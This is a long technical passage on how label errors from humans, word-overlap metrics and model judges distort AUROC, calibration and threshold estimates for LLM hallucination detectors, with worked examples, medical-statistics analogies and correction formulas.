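The second set of labels comes from a judge, so the differences only show how much two imperfect labelers disagree. Perplexity's true AUROC could be above or below 0.584, so its distance from 0.852 is unknown.

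*A Tale of Two Error Categories* has human labels for about 100 answers per combination of model and dataset. Under those labels, predictive entropy, which measures how spread out the probabilities of possible answers are, was the worst of seven detectors on Qwen2.5 7B's TriviaQA answers, with an AUROC of 0.67. Under the labelers that agreed least with people, it averaged 0.96 and usually ranked first. The best detector under the human labels, which checks how many resampled answers are consistent with the original, fell from 0.82 to 0.71 and usually ranked sixth or seventh. Independent label errors move AUROC toward 0.5 on average, so they can't be expected to raise 0.67 to 0.96. Chance may have contributed, since a very strict labeler marks few of the 100 answers right.

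Even among labelers with an F1 of 0.8 to 0.9 against human verdicts, some reproduced the human ranking of detectors much better than others. ROUGE-L at a threshold of 0.1 and GPT-5.4-mini were about equally accurate on Llama 8B's TriviaQA answers, but ROUGE-L's errors seemed to hurt verbalized confidence more, while GPT-5.4-mini's seemed to hurt sequence probability more. These pairings come from the paper's plots of a few errors, so they are tentative.

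### How far judges avoid the length problem

Santilli and colleagues recommend model judges because these judges make fewer errors and their errors depend less on answer length. Those advantages depend on the judge's instructions. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two criteria that a prompt can express. Under reference faithfulness, an answer is wrong if it contains anything the reference doesn't support. Under factual correctness, it is wrong only if it contradicts the reference or makes a false specific claim. The two criteria give different labels to a right answer that adds a true detail the reference doesn't support, and longer answers have more room for such details.

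Seven judges marked 900 answers from three models, using prompts for faithfulness and for correctness, and a human annotator labeled the same answers for factual correctness. With the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 rejected 144 of Mistral's 147 correct answers. With the correctness prompt, it rejected only 40 of them, but it accepted 17 wrong answers, up from none. Claude Opus 4.7 rejected only 28 of the correct answers with the faithfulness prompt, so the same instruction can produce very different judgments from different models.

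Valjakka and colleagues then removed the added details from a set of answers and had them judged again with the faithfulness prompt. The share of correct answers that were marked wrong fell from 52.9% to 23.2%. They didn't test detectors, but a judge that rejects correct answers for being elaborate would favor a length detector, as ROUGE does.

They classify the semantic entropy study's prompt, which asks whether two answers mean the same thing, as a faithfulness prompt. Santilli and colleagues used that prompt and found no sign of length bias, possibly because their answers were single sentences with little room for elaboration. The result may not hold for longer answers.

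The two detector studies also differ on how well length detects hallucinations when a judge supplies the labels. In Santilli and colleagues' results, length ranks last. In *The Illusion of Progress*, with example answers in the prompt, the average length of several sampled answers had a mean AUROC of 0.713 on Mistral, second only to semantic entropy at 0.732. On Llama, the variation in length scored 0.751, compared with 0.773 for semantic entropy.

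Length may be a real signal of error in that study. A model that doesn't know the answer may ramble, and one false statement can lead to others. The study also counted refusals as wrong, and these may differ in length from ordinary answers. Alternatively, the judge, GPT-4o-mini, may wrongly reject long answers. Computing the length baseline's AUROC on human labels would help to separate these explanations, because length would still predict errors there if the signal were real.

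### When the detector is built from the judge

A judge and a detector can share biases other than length bias. Many detectors are language models that assess an answer, and if a similar model supplies the labels, both may make the same mistakes. Chen and colleagues tested this on TRIVIA+, their benchmark of answers based on source texts, by scoring the same detectors with human labels and with several kinds of noisy labels. Each cell gives F1, then accuracy.

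| Test labels | Few-shot judge | Judge with optimized prompt | SelfCheckGPT | Fine-tuned Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.692 / 0.738 | 0.670 / 0.718 | 0.675 / 0.757 | 0.663 / 0.727 |
| Model judge | 0.929 / 0.930 | 0.912 / 0.913 | 0.763 / 0.747 | 0.708 / 0.685 |
| Dissenting annotator | 0.682 / 0.716 | 0.664 / 0.699 | 0.678 / 0.710 | 0.664 / 0.716 |
| Random flips | 0.613 / 0.656 | 0.607 / 0.648 | 0.611 / 0.578 | 0.620 / 0.605 |

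The few-shot judge is a model judge used as a detector, with three examples of misclassified answers in its prompt. SelfCheckGPT checks an answer against other sampled answers. The "dissenting annotator" labels replace some final labels with those of an annotator who disagreed.

The few-shot judge scored highest on the labels with the most errors. Its F1 was 0.929 on the judge's labels, 0.692 on human labels and 0.613 on randomly flipped labels. The paper gives a noise level of 15% for all the schemes, but it also reports that the judge's labels are only 74.9% accurate, so about 25% are wrong.

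The few-shot judge and the labeler share most of their errors. The judge is wrong on about 26 of every 100 answers and the labeler on about 25. Since they agree on 93, they must both be wrong on about 22. If their errors were conditionally independent, they would agree on only about 63.

The labeler is probably almost the same program as the detector. Chen and colleagues also tested the plain judge, without added examples, as a detector. Its accuracy against human labels is 74.9%, exactly the same as that of the judge's labels, and they report no score for it against the judge's labels. This makes the test an extreme case, but an evaluator could easily repeat it by accident by labeling a test set with a judge and then testing a detector made by improving that judge's prompt.

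For the other two detectors, F1 rose but accuracy fell. The judge labeled about 47% of the answers as wrong, compared with about 35% for people, and a larger share of positive labels makes a high F1 easier to reach. The results for these detectors are therefore weak evidence of shared errors, even though SelfCheckGPT used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same model as the few-shot judge.

Human annotators' mistakes can also overlap with a detector's. If 15% of the labels were wrong for reasons unrelated to the few-shot judge's errors, its measured accuracy should be about 0.67. It was 0.656 when labels were flipped at random, but 0.716 with the dissenting annotator's labels. Some answers are probably hard for both people and models to judge, and Chen and colleagues also suspect that these labels are wrong mainly on hard cases.

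Santilli and colleagues expected that when the judge and the detector use the same model, a good judge's low error rate would limit the damage. That is reasonable for short trivia answers, where a judge may be wrong on one answer in twenty. TRIVIA+ shows what can happen when the judge is wrong on one answer in four.

### Other tests of overlap from 2026

*A Tale of Two Error Categories* gives a more ordinary example, in which Llama 3.1 8B both wrote the answers and judged them. The wrong answers it accepted as a judge tended to be ones it had given high length-normalized probability when writing them. A detector that uses those probabilities is therefore scored as correct when it is confident in these wrong answers. The evidence is again a plot of a few errors on 100 questions, but it shows the mechanism with a standard detector that doesn't use a judge prompt.

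Other checks test whether a judge is lenient toward its own answers. In *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was both the judge and one of the models under test. The researchers compared the judge's agreement with human annotators on its own outputs and on those of GPT-5-nano, and concluded that it wasn't merely favoring its own family. The human study had only 150 examples split among several models, so it could have missed a moderate bias.

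The counts published by Valjakka and colleagues allow a similar check with more answers. With the correctness prompt, Gemma 2 9B accepted 33% of its own wrong answers, 28% of Llama 3 8B's and 40% of Mistral's. Llama accepted 63% of its own, 51% of Gemma's and 76% of Mistral's. Both judges accepted Mistral's wrong answers more often than their own. Valjakka and colleagues don't treat these cases as evidence that self-judging is unbiased, and some favoritism could be hidden if one model's errors are harder to spot than another's.

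A judge can distort AUROC even if it accepts the same share of wrong answers from every model, say 30%. If the wrong answers it accepts from its own model are the ones that model gave with the most confidence, a confidence-based detector still gets an inflated AUROC. An evaluator therefore has to compare the detector's scores on the wrong answers the judge rejected with its scores on those the judge accepted, and do the same for the right answers.

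The usual precaution is to use different models as judges. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) used Qwen2.5 32B to label its training data and Llama 3.1 70B to label its test data, to rule out any dependency between the two. This should prevent a trained detector from scoring higher because it learned one judge's quirks. The labels may still be dependent, because both judges compare answers with the dataset's reference answers and will tend to repeat any error in them. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* also found that judges from different providers can make strongly correlated errors.

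### Correlated errors in medical tests

Medical researchers call the TRIVIA+ problem incorporation bias, which arises when the test under evaluation is part of the reference standard. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues note that a reference combining several tests can avoid this bias by leaving that test out. For hallucination detectors, this means not using a judge to produce the labels if it is also the detector being evaluated.

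Two tests can share errors without one being part of the other. Foody explains that reference errors that are independent of a classifier's own errors usually make the classifier look worse than it is, while strongly correlated errors make it look better. Correlation is especially likely when the classifier and the reference rely on the same phenomenon. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* discusses programs that detect inflammation around the root of a tooth in an X-ray, where the reference is sometimes an expert's reading of the same X-ray. If the X-ray doesn't show the inflammation, the program and the expert can both miss it.

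That review separates a reference's independence from its accuracy. A blinded reading of a three-dimensional scan is independent of the X-ray, but it still misses about 10% of the disease found in tissue. The review also covers whether the reference measures what the program claims to find. An expert reading of the X-ray is adequate for a program that claims only to find dark areas in the image, but not for one that claims to find disease. The distinction between faithfulness and factual correctness is similar. A judge from another company may be independent of the detector and usually accurate about what the reference text supports, but still give the wrong labels for a study of factual errors.

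Correlated errors can also make a biased result look plausible. In the constructed example from *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, the new test's true sensitivity is 80% and its true specificity is about 90%. The last two columns below show its apparent sensitivity and specificity against test B, a second imperfect reference.

| Correlation with test B | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent specificity |
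|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 87.0% |
| 0.4 | 66.8% | 93.5% |
| 0.7 | 78.6% | 98.3% |

At a correlation of 0.7, the sensitivity is nearly right, but only because two large errors cancel. The specificity is about eight points too high. Similarly, a detector's AUROC under judge labels might match its AUROC under expert labels even though the judge's errors are strongly related to the detector's scores.

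Comparisons between tests are often more robust to an imperfect reference than the figures for each test. In the simulations of *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, an imperfect reference caused only limited bias in the difference between two tests' sensitivities or specificities in realistic settings. The bias was strong only when one test's errors were strongly correlated with the reference's and the other's were not. Using judge labels to compare two entropy-based detectors is therefore less risky than using them to compare an entropy-based detector with one built from the judge.

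Knowing the labeler's overall error rates is not enough to correct such a comparison. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues simulated tests whose errors were correlated with the reference's, and all the standard corrections they tried performed poorly because these methods assume conditional independence.

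## What label errors do to calibration estimates

Penso (2025) points out in *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* that label errors distort calibration estimates only by changing the measured share of right answers, and do not change the stated confidence. The distortion is easiest to see in a single confidence bin.

### The effect in one bin

Suppose a share $a$ of the answers in a bin is right. The labeler accepts most of these, and also some of the wrong ones, so the share it marks right is

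$$a_{\text{obs}} = a\times\text{specificity} + (1-a)(1-\text{sensitivity})$$

Lee and colleagues apply the same arithmetic to the accuracy of a whole test set. Applying it to each bin assumes that the labeler's error rates don't change with confidence. The table compares three labelers: the one from the running example (sensitivity and specificity both 0.90), the right-or-wrong judge that Feng and colleagues tested (sensitivity 0.973, specificity 0.802), and a lenient one that accepts every right answer and 30% of the wrong ones.

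| True share right | Running example | Feng and colleagues' judge | Lenient labeler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.65 |
| 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.37 |

Rearranging the formula shows that the observed share is a straight line in the true one:

$$a_{\text{obs}} = (1-\text{sensitivity}) + (\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1)\,a$$

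Each labeler leaves one value of $a$ unchanged, the value at which it accepts as many wrong answers as it rejects right ones. This value is 0.50 for the running example, 0.12 for Feng and colleagues' judge and 1 for the lenient labeler. Label errors make bins above this value look less accurate than they are and bins below it look more accurate. Unlike the shrinkage factor for AUROC, the formula doesn't include prevalence, so the distortion in a bin stays the same when the rest of the test set changes.

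Label errors can therefore make a perfectly calibrated model look miscalibrated. If such a model gives half its answers a confidence of 0.95 and the other half 0.50, its true ECE is 0. With the labels from the running example, its measured ECE is 0.5 × 0.09 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.045. With Feng and colleagues' judge, the measured ECE is 0.136, and the model looks badly overconfident.

Label errors can also make a miscalibrated model seem perfectly calibrated. Suppose the answers in a bin have a confidence of 0.86, but only 80% of them are right. The lenient labeler accepts all the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones, so the measured accuracy is 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.86. This equals the confidence, so the results don't show that the model is overconfident.

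Label errors can change ECE by at most the overall proportion of mislabeled answers, even if the errors depend on confidence. This is because the observed share of right answers in each bin differs from the true share by at most the proportion of mislabeled answers in that bin, and ECE averages over the bins. If 10% of the labels are wrong, a measured ECE of 0.30 implies a true ECE of at least 0.20, but a measured 0.05 is compatible with anything from 0 to 0.15. Evaluators can therefore detect severe miscalibration with noisy labels, but they can't confirm that a model is well calibrated to within a few points.

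Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, show that a larger test set generally doesn't remove this bias, and that majority voting doesn't necessarily remove it either. Voting can reduce it, though. If three labelers had the error rates from the running example and made errors independently, their majority label would be wrong on 2.8% of answers, so a bin that is 95% right would appear to be 92% right instead of 86%.

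### Why the ranking of methods can change

Independent label errors do not change the expected order of detectors by AUROC, but they can change the order by calibration error. Calibration error depends on the distance between a method's stated confidence and the share of answers labeled correct, and label errors can move that share closer to one method's confidence and further from another's.

Suppose two methods score the same answers, half from a group in which 95% are right and half from a group in which 50% are right. Method P assigns confidences of 0.95 and 0.50, which match the groups' true accuracies. Method Q assigns 0.86 and 0.50, so it is underconfident about the first group. The labels come from the labeler in the running example.

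| | True ECE | Measured ECE | True Brier score | Measured Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method P | 0 | 0.045 | 0.149 | 0.189 |
| Method Q | 0.045 | 0 | 0.153 | 0.185 |

Both methods put the answers in the same order, so they have the same AUROC under any labels. But the noisy labels reverse their ranking by ECE, and a larger test set would only make the wrong ranking look more certain. Evaluators often make such comparisons because, as *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes, the same model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and poorly calibrated verbalized confidence, or the reverse.

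The Brier score reverses the ranking too. For answers with confidence $c$, of which a share $a$ is right, its expected value is

$$(c-a)^2 + a(1-a)$$

With noisy labels, $a_{\text{obs}}$ replaces $a$ in both terms. The second term usually grows, which raises the scores of all methods, and a method now minimizes the first term by matching the labeler's acceptance rate. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so a method gets its best expected score by stating the true probability of the outcome, and with noisy labels that outcome is the labeler's verdict. The same is true of log loss, which can penalize confident methods much more heavily. A right answer with a confidence of 0.99 adds 0.01 to the total log loss if the labeler accepts it and 4.6 if not.

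Rank-calibration error, which Liu and colleagues credit to Huang and colleagues (2024), avoids this problem. It measures whether answers with higher confidence are more often right, using only the rank order of the confidences and of the shares of right answers. Label errors don't change the expected ranks as long as the labeler's sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 1 and don't vary with confidence. But rank-calibration error doesn't measure whether 80% of the answers with a confidence of 0.80 are right.

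### Evidence from language models

There is little direct evidence of how much labelers distort calibration estimates for language models. Santilli and colleagues studied AUROC, and Amit and colleagues' label-noise analysis also covers only AUROC. A direct test would compute ECE twice on the same answers, once with expert labels and once with a judge's.

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest large study. It checked Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 very hard questions from many fields. Experts accepted 668 questions as they were, corrected 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Most of the faulty reference answers were simply incorrect, so a model that gave the right answer would have been marked wrong. The table shows calibration error, on a scale from 0 to 100, for the questions whose wording or reference answer changed.

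| Model | Original questions | Corrected questions |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 | 83 | 47 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 79 | 44 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74 | 45 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70 | 39 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70 | 28 |
| GPT-5.2 | 63 | 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59 | 27 |

After the correction, much of the apparent overconfidence disappeared. GPT-5.2's accuracy on these questions rose from 14% to 52%, and its calibration error on the full benchmark fell from 45 to 36. The correction also changed how models compared with each other. Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 went from tied to 11 points apart, and Qwen3-Max-Thinking went from five points worse than Gemini 3 Pro to one point better.

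Label errors don't explain all of this change. The experts also rewrote unclear questions, and the models' average confidence rose by 2 to 11 points on questions whose wording had been faulty. Repeated failures by strong models could prompt a second look at a question, so the experts were probably more likely to find errors that had counted against the models than errors that had favored them. The metric is a smoothed version of calibration error that gives large gaps extra weight, so the figures are not ECEs.

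*Mind the Confidence Gap* (2025) instead varied the judge, computing its results and reliability diagrams (plots of accuracy against confidence) both with each model judging its own answers and with GPT-4o-mini judging all of them. The smaller models sometimes misclassified answers and failed to recognize refusals, so the study used GPT-4o-mini for its main results. On a sample of 100 answers checked by three people, GPT-4o-mini's kappa was 0.82, which is good overall agreement but doesn't show whether the remaining errors fall on high-confidence or low-confidence answers.

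Some miscalibration is too large for a reasonably accurate labeler to have caused. Using exact labels and the average token probability as confidence, Amit and colleagues found that ECE rose from about 0.2 near the start of a long answer to more than 0.5 near the end. A judge that mislabeled 10% of the items could have changed either figure by at most 0.10.

### When error rates vary with confidence

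The straight-line formula fails if the labeler's error rates differ across confidence levels, which is likely in practice. The length bias of word-overlap labels can lower specificity in the low-confidence bins, and misconceptions that a judge shares with the answering model can lower sensitivity in the high-confidence bins.

The next example combines both effects. The model is perfectly calibrated and has equal numbers of answers in the two bins.

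| Confidence and true share right | Sensitivity | Specificity | Observed share right | Share expected from overall rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.951 | 0.876 |
| 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.425 | 0.500 |

The labels distort the lower bin and leave the upper one alone. The labeler's sensitivity and specificity over all the answers, both 0.918, would lead an evaluator to expect the reverse. Correcting the upper bin with these overall rates would give an impossible accuracy of 104%, so the evaluator needs error rates for each confidence level.

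Errors of this kind can also hide overconfidence in high-confidence answers, where it matters most. Suppose a model assigns 0.95 confidence to each answer in a group, but only 80% are right. If the judge accepts all the right answers and three quarters of the wrong ones, it marks 95% of the group right, and the model looks calibrated on that group. The same judge may reject nearly all the wrong answers that the model gave with low confidence, so its overall error rate can still be low.

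Hanada and Futami exclude this case from their theory by assuming that error rates are the same at every score. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also leaves to future work judge error rates that vary with an answer's features or difficulty.

### Recalibrating on noisy labels

A recalibration function, which maps a detector's scores to probabilities, learns to predict the labeler's verdict if it is fitted to noisy labels. In the running example, the labeler accepts 86% of the answers to which method P assigns a confidence of 0.95, so recalibrating P on these labels lowers their confidence to 0.86. This turns method P into method Q. The measured ECE falls from 0.045 to 0, while the true ECE rises from 0 to 0.045.

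Hanada and Futami observed this on real human labels. They recalibrated an image model's probability that a picture shows an animal rather than a vehicle, using the average of three people's labels. ECE measured on those averaged labels fell from 2.8% to 0.5%, but ECE measured on the dataset's original labels rose. They also added simulated label errors to four datasets on subjects such as income and credit, and recalibrated models with three common methods. True ECE rose in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and method, and barely changed in the other. On a mortgage dataset, it rose from 6.4% to between 11.4% and 15.3%.

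Penso tested temperature scaling on medical images. Temperature scaling divides the model's raw outputs by a single number, the temperature, before converting them into probabilities. A higher temperature usually lowers confidence. Penso replaced 20% of the labels used for fitting with other classes chosen at random, then measured calibration error on clean test labels. The figures below are for ResNet-50, one of three image models in the study, and use a version of ECE that puts the same number of images in each bin.

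| Dataset | Before scaling | Scaled on clean labels | Scaled on noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 4.6% | 1.6% | 11.8% |
| Skin lesions | 3.5% | 2.0% | 18.8% |
| Colon tissue | 11.5% | 2.2% | 13.0% |

Temperature scaling on noisy labels made calibration worse in eight of the nine combinations of dataset and model. The bin formula explains how much worse. The skin-lesion model was right on 91% of images, and with seven classes a random wrong label seldom matches a wrong prediction, so the noisy labels made its accuracy appear to be about 73%. This made the model look overconfident, and temperature scaling lowered its confidence to match the apparent accuracy.

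Recalibrating on noisy labels can still help if the model was badly calibrated to begin with. On a balanced version of the chest X-ray data, with 20% noise in both the training labels and the labels used to fit the scaling, recalibration reduced calibration error from 21.3% to 10.5%. Fitting the scaling on clean labels reduced it to 3.3%.

ECE alone may not reveal how label errors have changed a classifier's calibration, even with clean test labels, because it ignores whether confidence is too high or too low. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) trained a classifier on labels with added errors and fitted its temperatures on labels from the same file. Without added errors, the classifier was overconfident, with average confidence 6.6 points above accuracy and an ECE of 7.0%. With 10% of the labels randomly changed, it was underconfident, with average confidence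 4.6 points below accuracy, but ECE was still 6.4%. The experiment can't separate the effect of noisy training from that of noisy recalibration, and it had only one run for each type and level of noise. Even so, it is a good reason to report average confidence minus accuracy alongside ECE.

### Acceptance thresholds

Many systems show an answer only if its confidence is above a threshold, and evaluators choose the threshold to keep the error rate low. If 5% of the answers shown are wrong, the labeler from the running example would mark 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 14% of them wrong, and about two thirds of the answers marked wrong would be correct. With Feng and colleagues' judge, the measured error rate for the same answers would be 24%.

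Strict labels can make a target error rate impossible to reach. Even if every accepted answer were right, the labeler in the running example would mark 10% wrong. An evaluator who requires a measured error rate of 5% would keep raising the threshold and discarding good answers, and could meet the target only by chance on a small set. A lenient labeler makes the measured error rate too low. If it marks 30% of the wrong answers and all the right ones as right, a measured error rate of 5% means that about 7% of the accepted answers are wrong.

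Other evaluators choose a threshold to catch a given share of the wrong answers. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025) did this for 19 detectors in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, setting the thresholds on 500 answers and testing them on 1,000 others. When both sets came from TriviaQA, semantic entropy caught a share of Llama 3 8B's wrong answers that differed from the target by 3.5 percentage points on average, and P(True) did equally well. When the thresholds were set on mathematics problems instead, the average difference grew to 7.3 points for semantic entropy and 25.5 for P(True).

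GPT-4o-mini supplied the labels for both setting and testing the thresholds. The small differences on TriviaQA therefore show that the thresholds caught the intended share of the answers GPT-4o-mini marked wrong, which may not be the intended share of truly wrong answers. In the running example, where 31% of the answers marked wrong are right, suppose a threshold flags 90% of the truly wrong answers and 30% of the right ones. If label errors are independent of the scores, the evaluator would measure a catch rate of only 72%. To raise the measured rate to 90%, the evaluator would have to flag many more right answers, even though the original threshold already caught 90% of the truly wrong ones.

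## Correcting AUROC and calibration with a sample of expert labels

An evaluator with expert labels for some of the answers can try to correct AUROC and calibration for label errors. Medical statisticians make this kind of correction in two ways. The first treats the reference test's error rates as known and solves algebraically for the corrected values. The second treats the true status as missing for most patients and estimates it from the other data the study recorded about them. The 2019 review by Umemneku Chikere and colleagues lists seven methods of the first kind and 51 for studies that verify only some patients. The first approach is simpler, but it fails when label errors are related to the detector's scores.

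### Working backward from known error rates

Rogan and Gladen published the simplest correction in 1978, to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The answers marked wrong are the wrong answers that the labeler caught plus the right answers that it rejected. If $\pi$ is the true share of wrong answers and $m$ the share marked wrong,

$$m = \pi\times\text{sensitivity} + (1-\pi)(1-\text{specificity})$$

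Solving for $\pi$ gives the Rogan-Gladen estimate:

$$\pi = \frac{m+\text{specificity}-1}{\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1}$$

In the running example, 26% of the answers are marked wrong and both rates are 0.90, so the estimate is 0.16/0.80 = 0.20, the true share.

When wrong answers are rare, a small error in the specificity can change the estimate a lot. If 5% of answers are wrong, the same labeler marks 14% as wrong. An evaluator who believes the specificity is 0.93 will estimate that 8.4% of the answers are wrong, and one who believes it is 0.87 will estimate 1.3%.

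Gart and Buck, Staquet and colleagues, and Brenner extended the idea to the sensitivity and specificity of a new test. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues showed in 2021 that the first two methods are equivalent. Staquet's estimate of sensitivity amounts to applying the Rogan-Gladen formula separately to the patients who test positive on the new test and to all patients, then dividing the first count by the second. The calculation requires conditional independence.

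One of their clinical examples is a cell test for precancerous changes in patients with HIV. The reference was a biopsy with a sensitivity of 0.74 and a specificity of 0.91. Of the 62 patients with a positive biopsy, the cell test found 40, an apparent sensitivity of 0.65. The Rogan-Gladen formula estimates that there were about 59 true cases and that the cell test found about 53 of them, so the corrected sensitivity is 0.89. Brenner's formula gives 0.50. In the version they tested, it counts every patient with a positive biopsy as 0.74 of a case and every other patient as 0.09 of a case, regardless of the cell test result. The biopsy's errors have already mixed patients who have precancerous changes with patients who don't, and this weighting mixes them further instead of separating them.

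In their simulations, Staquet's method recovered the true values under conditional independence and Brenner's did not. But when prevalence was below 10% or above 90%, Staquet's method could return a sensitivity below 0 or above 1. The published interval for the 0.89, from 0.79 to 0.95, is too narrow because it is the ordinary interval for a proportion of 62 patients and ignores the uncertainty that the correction adds. A direct calculation gives a standard error of about 0.10, which would widen the interval to run from about 0.69 to above 1, even if the biopsy's error rates were known exactly.

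### Correcting a calibration bin

For a confidence bin, the quantity of interest is the share of right answers, and the same algebra gives

$$a = \frac{a_{\text{obs}}-(1-\text{sensitivity})}{\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1}$$

If the labeler accepts 86% of the answers in a bin, the bin's corrected accuracy is (0.86 − 0.10)/0.80 = 0.95. Correcting every bin before computing ECE also restores the correct ranking of the two methods compared earlier. The ECE of method P, which is perfectly calibrated, goes from 0.045 back to 0, and the ECE of the underconfident method Q goes from 0 back to 0.045.

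Dividing by 0.80 also enlarges random error. In a bin of 100 answers where the true share of correct answers is 0.95, the estimated share has a standard error of 0.022 with true labels and 0.043 after correction. ECE turns this noise into apparent miscalibration because it averages the sizes of the gaps between confidence and accuracy, ignoring their direction. A perfectly calibrated bin of this size would show an average gap of about 0.035 after correction, compared with 0.017 with true labels. Corrected ECE therefore needs fewer, larger bins.

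The Brier score doesn't have this problem. For a confidence $c$ and a label $y$ that is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, $(c-y)^2$ equals $c^2+(1-2c)y$, which is linear in $y$. The evaluator can therefore replace the share marked right with the corrected share, and the label errors average out. This correction brings Method P's Brier score from 0.189 back to 0.149.

If the labeler's error rates vary with confidence, each bin needs its own. Sensitivity is hard to estimate in the high-confidence bins, where few answers are wrong. It is easier to have experts check some answers of each label in each bin and use the predictive values:

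$$a = (\text{share marked right})\times\text{NPV} + (\text{share marked wrong})\times(1-\text{PPV})$$

In the earlier example where overall error rates implied an impossible accuracy of 104%, the labeler marked 95.1% of the answers in the top bin correct. Of those, 97.9% were actually correct, as were 39% of the answers it marked incorrect. From these figures, the formula gives the bin's true accuracy of 95%. The formula holds however the labeling errors arise, as long as the answers to check are chosen at random within each group.

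### Inverting the shrinkage formula

Independent label errors multiply AUROC's distance from 0.5 by PPV + NPV − 1, so dividing by the same factor restores it:

$$A = 0.5 + \frac{A_{\text{obs}}-0.5}{\text{PPV}+\text{NPV}-1}$$

In the running example, the corrected AUROC is 0.5 + 0.233/0.665 = 0.85. Using Staquet's formulas at every threshold and measuring the area under the corrected curve gives the same value.

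Dividing by the same factor also increases the standard error. With 1,000 answers, the measured AUROC of 0.733 has a standard error of about 0.02, and the corrected AUROC has a standard error of at least 0.03. If only 5% of the answers were wrong, the factor would be 0.316, and a standard error of 0.02 would become 0.063.

These figures are minimums because the factor is also an estimate. Suppose experts check 100 answers marked wrong and 100 marked right. The factor then has a standard error of about 0.05, which raises the standard error of the corrected AUROC to about 0.04. The evaluator could instead ignore the automated labels, have experts label 200 random answers, and compute AUROC on those. If the scores are normally distributed, this direct estimate has a standard error of about 0.033, so inverting the formula has no advantage with a validation sample of this size. The direct estimate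 also doesn't assume anything about label errors.

The correction also can't change which detector ranks first on a given test set, because it applies the same factor to every detector. It is more useful for comparing AUROC across test sets with different shares of wrong answers. An evaluator can calculate the factor for a new test set from the labeler's sensitivity and specificity and the share of answers marked wrong in that set, so they can reuse an old validation sample if the labeler's error rates haven't changed.

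### When the correction makes AUROC worse

The detector that only measures length has a true AUROC of 0.50, but a labeler that wrongly rejects 20% of right long answers raises the measured AUROC to 0.60. This labeler marks 280 answers wrong, of which 200 are actually wrong, and all 720 answers it marks right are right. PPV is therefore 0.714 and NPV is 1, so the factor is 0.714. The corrected AUROC is 0.5 + 0.099/0.714 = 0.64, which is further from the true value than the uncorrected 0.60.

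The errors are larger with the labeler that rejects half of the correct long answers. The factor is then 0.5, and the correction raises the useless detector's AUROC from 0.71 to 0.92. The second detector in that example has a true AUROC of 0.75, but the correction raises its measured AUROC only from 0.54 to 0.58.

A larger validation sample would not help, because these predictive values are already exact. The labeler's sensitivity of 1 and specificity of 0.90 also give the correct share of wrong answers, since the Rogan-Gladen estimate is (0.28 + 0.90 − 1)/0.90 = 0.20. This estimate needs only the labeler's average error rates, whereas AUROC also depends on which answers the labeler mislabels.

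### Using the score as well as the label

To allow for this, the evaluator can use both an answer's label and its detector score to estimate the chance that the answer is wrong. The length example has only four combinations of label and score.

| Answers | Number | Truly wrong | Chance of being wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long, marked wrong | 180 | 100 | 0.556 |
| Short, marked wrong | 100 | 100 | 1 |
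| Long, marked right | 320 | 0 | 0 |
| Short, marked right | 400 | 0 | 0 |

Every answer then counts partly as a wrong answer and partly as a right one. If answer $i$ has chance $\rho_i$ of being wrong, the pair in which $i$ plays the wrong answer and $j$ the right one gets the weight $\rho_i(1-\rho_j)$:

$$A = \frac{\sum_{i\neq j}\rho_i(1-\rho_j)\,c_{ij}}{\sum_{i\neq j}\rho_i(1-\rho_j)}$$

Here $c_{ij}$ is 1 if $i$ has the higher score, 0.5 for a tie and 0 otherwise. In the table, the weights add up to 100 long and 100 short wrong answers, and 400 long and 400 short right answers. Half of each group is long, so AUROC returns to 0.50.

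The estimated chance that an answer is wrong must depend on the detector's score as well as the label. If the evaluator used the label alone, every answer marked wrong in the running example would get a chance of 0.692 and every answer marked right would get 0.027. The weighted AUROC would be 0.686, further from the true 0.85 than the measured 0.733, because these weights mix right and wrong answers again, as Brenner's formula describes. Each detector also needs chances based on its own score. If the second detector catches long and short errors equally often, weights based only on the label and length would give it an AUROC of 0.65, while weights that also use its score would give the correct 0.75.

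The evaluator fits a model, such as a logistic regression, to the answers that experts checked. The model predicts the expert's verdict from the noisy label, the detector's score and their interaction. The evaluator then uses it to estimate, for every answer in the test set, the probability that an expert would judge the answer correct. Without the interaction, the model would assume that the label is equally informative at every score.

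Alonzo and Pepe (2005), in *Assessing accuracy of a continuous screening test*, developed this approach for studies in which only some patients get the definitive examination. Their method treats the automated label as one more recorded variable, like a patient's age or the result of a second test, so the label's errors don't have to be independent of the score.

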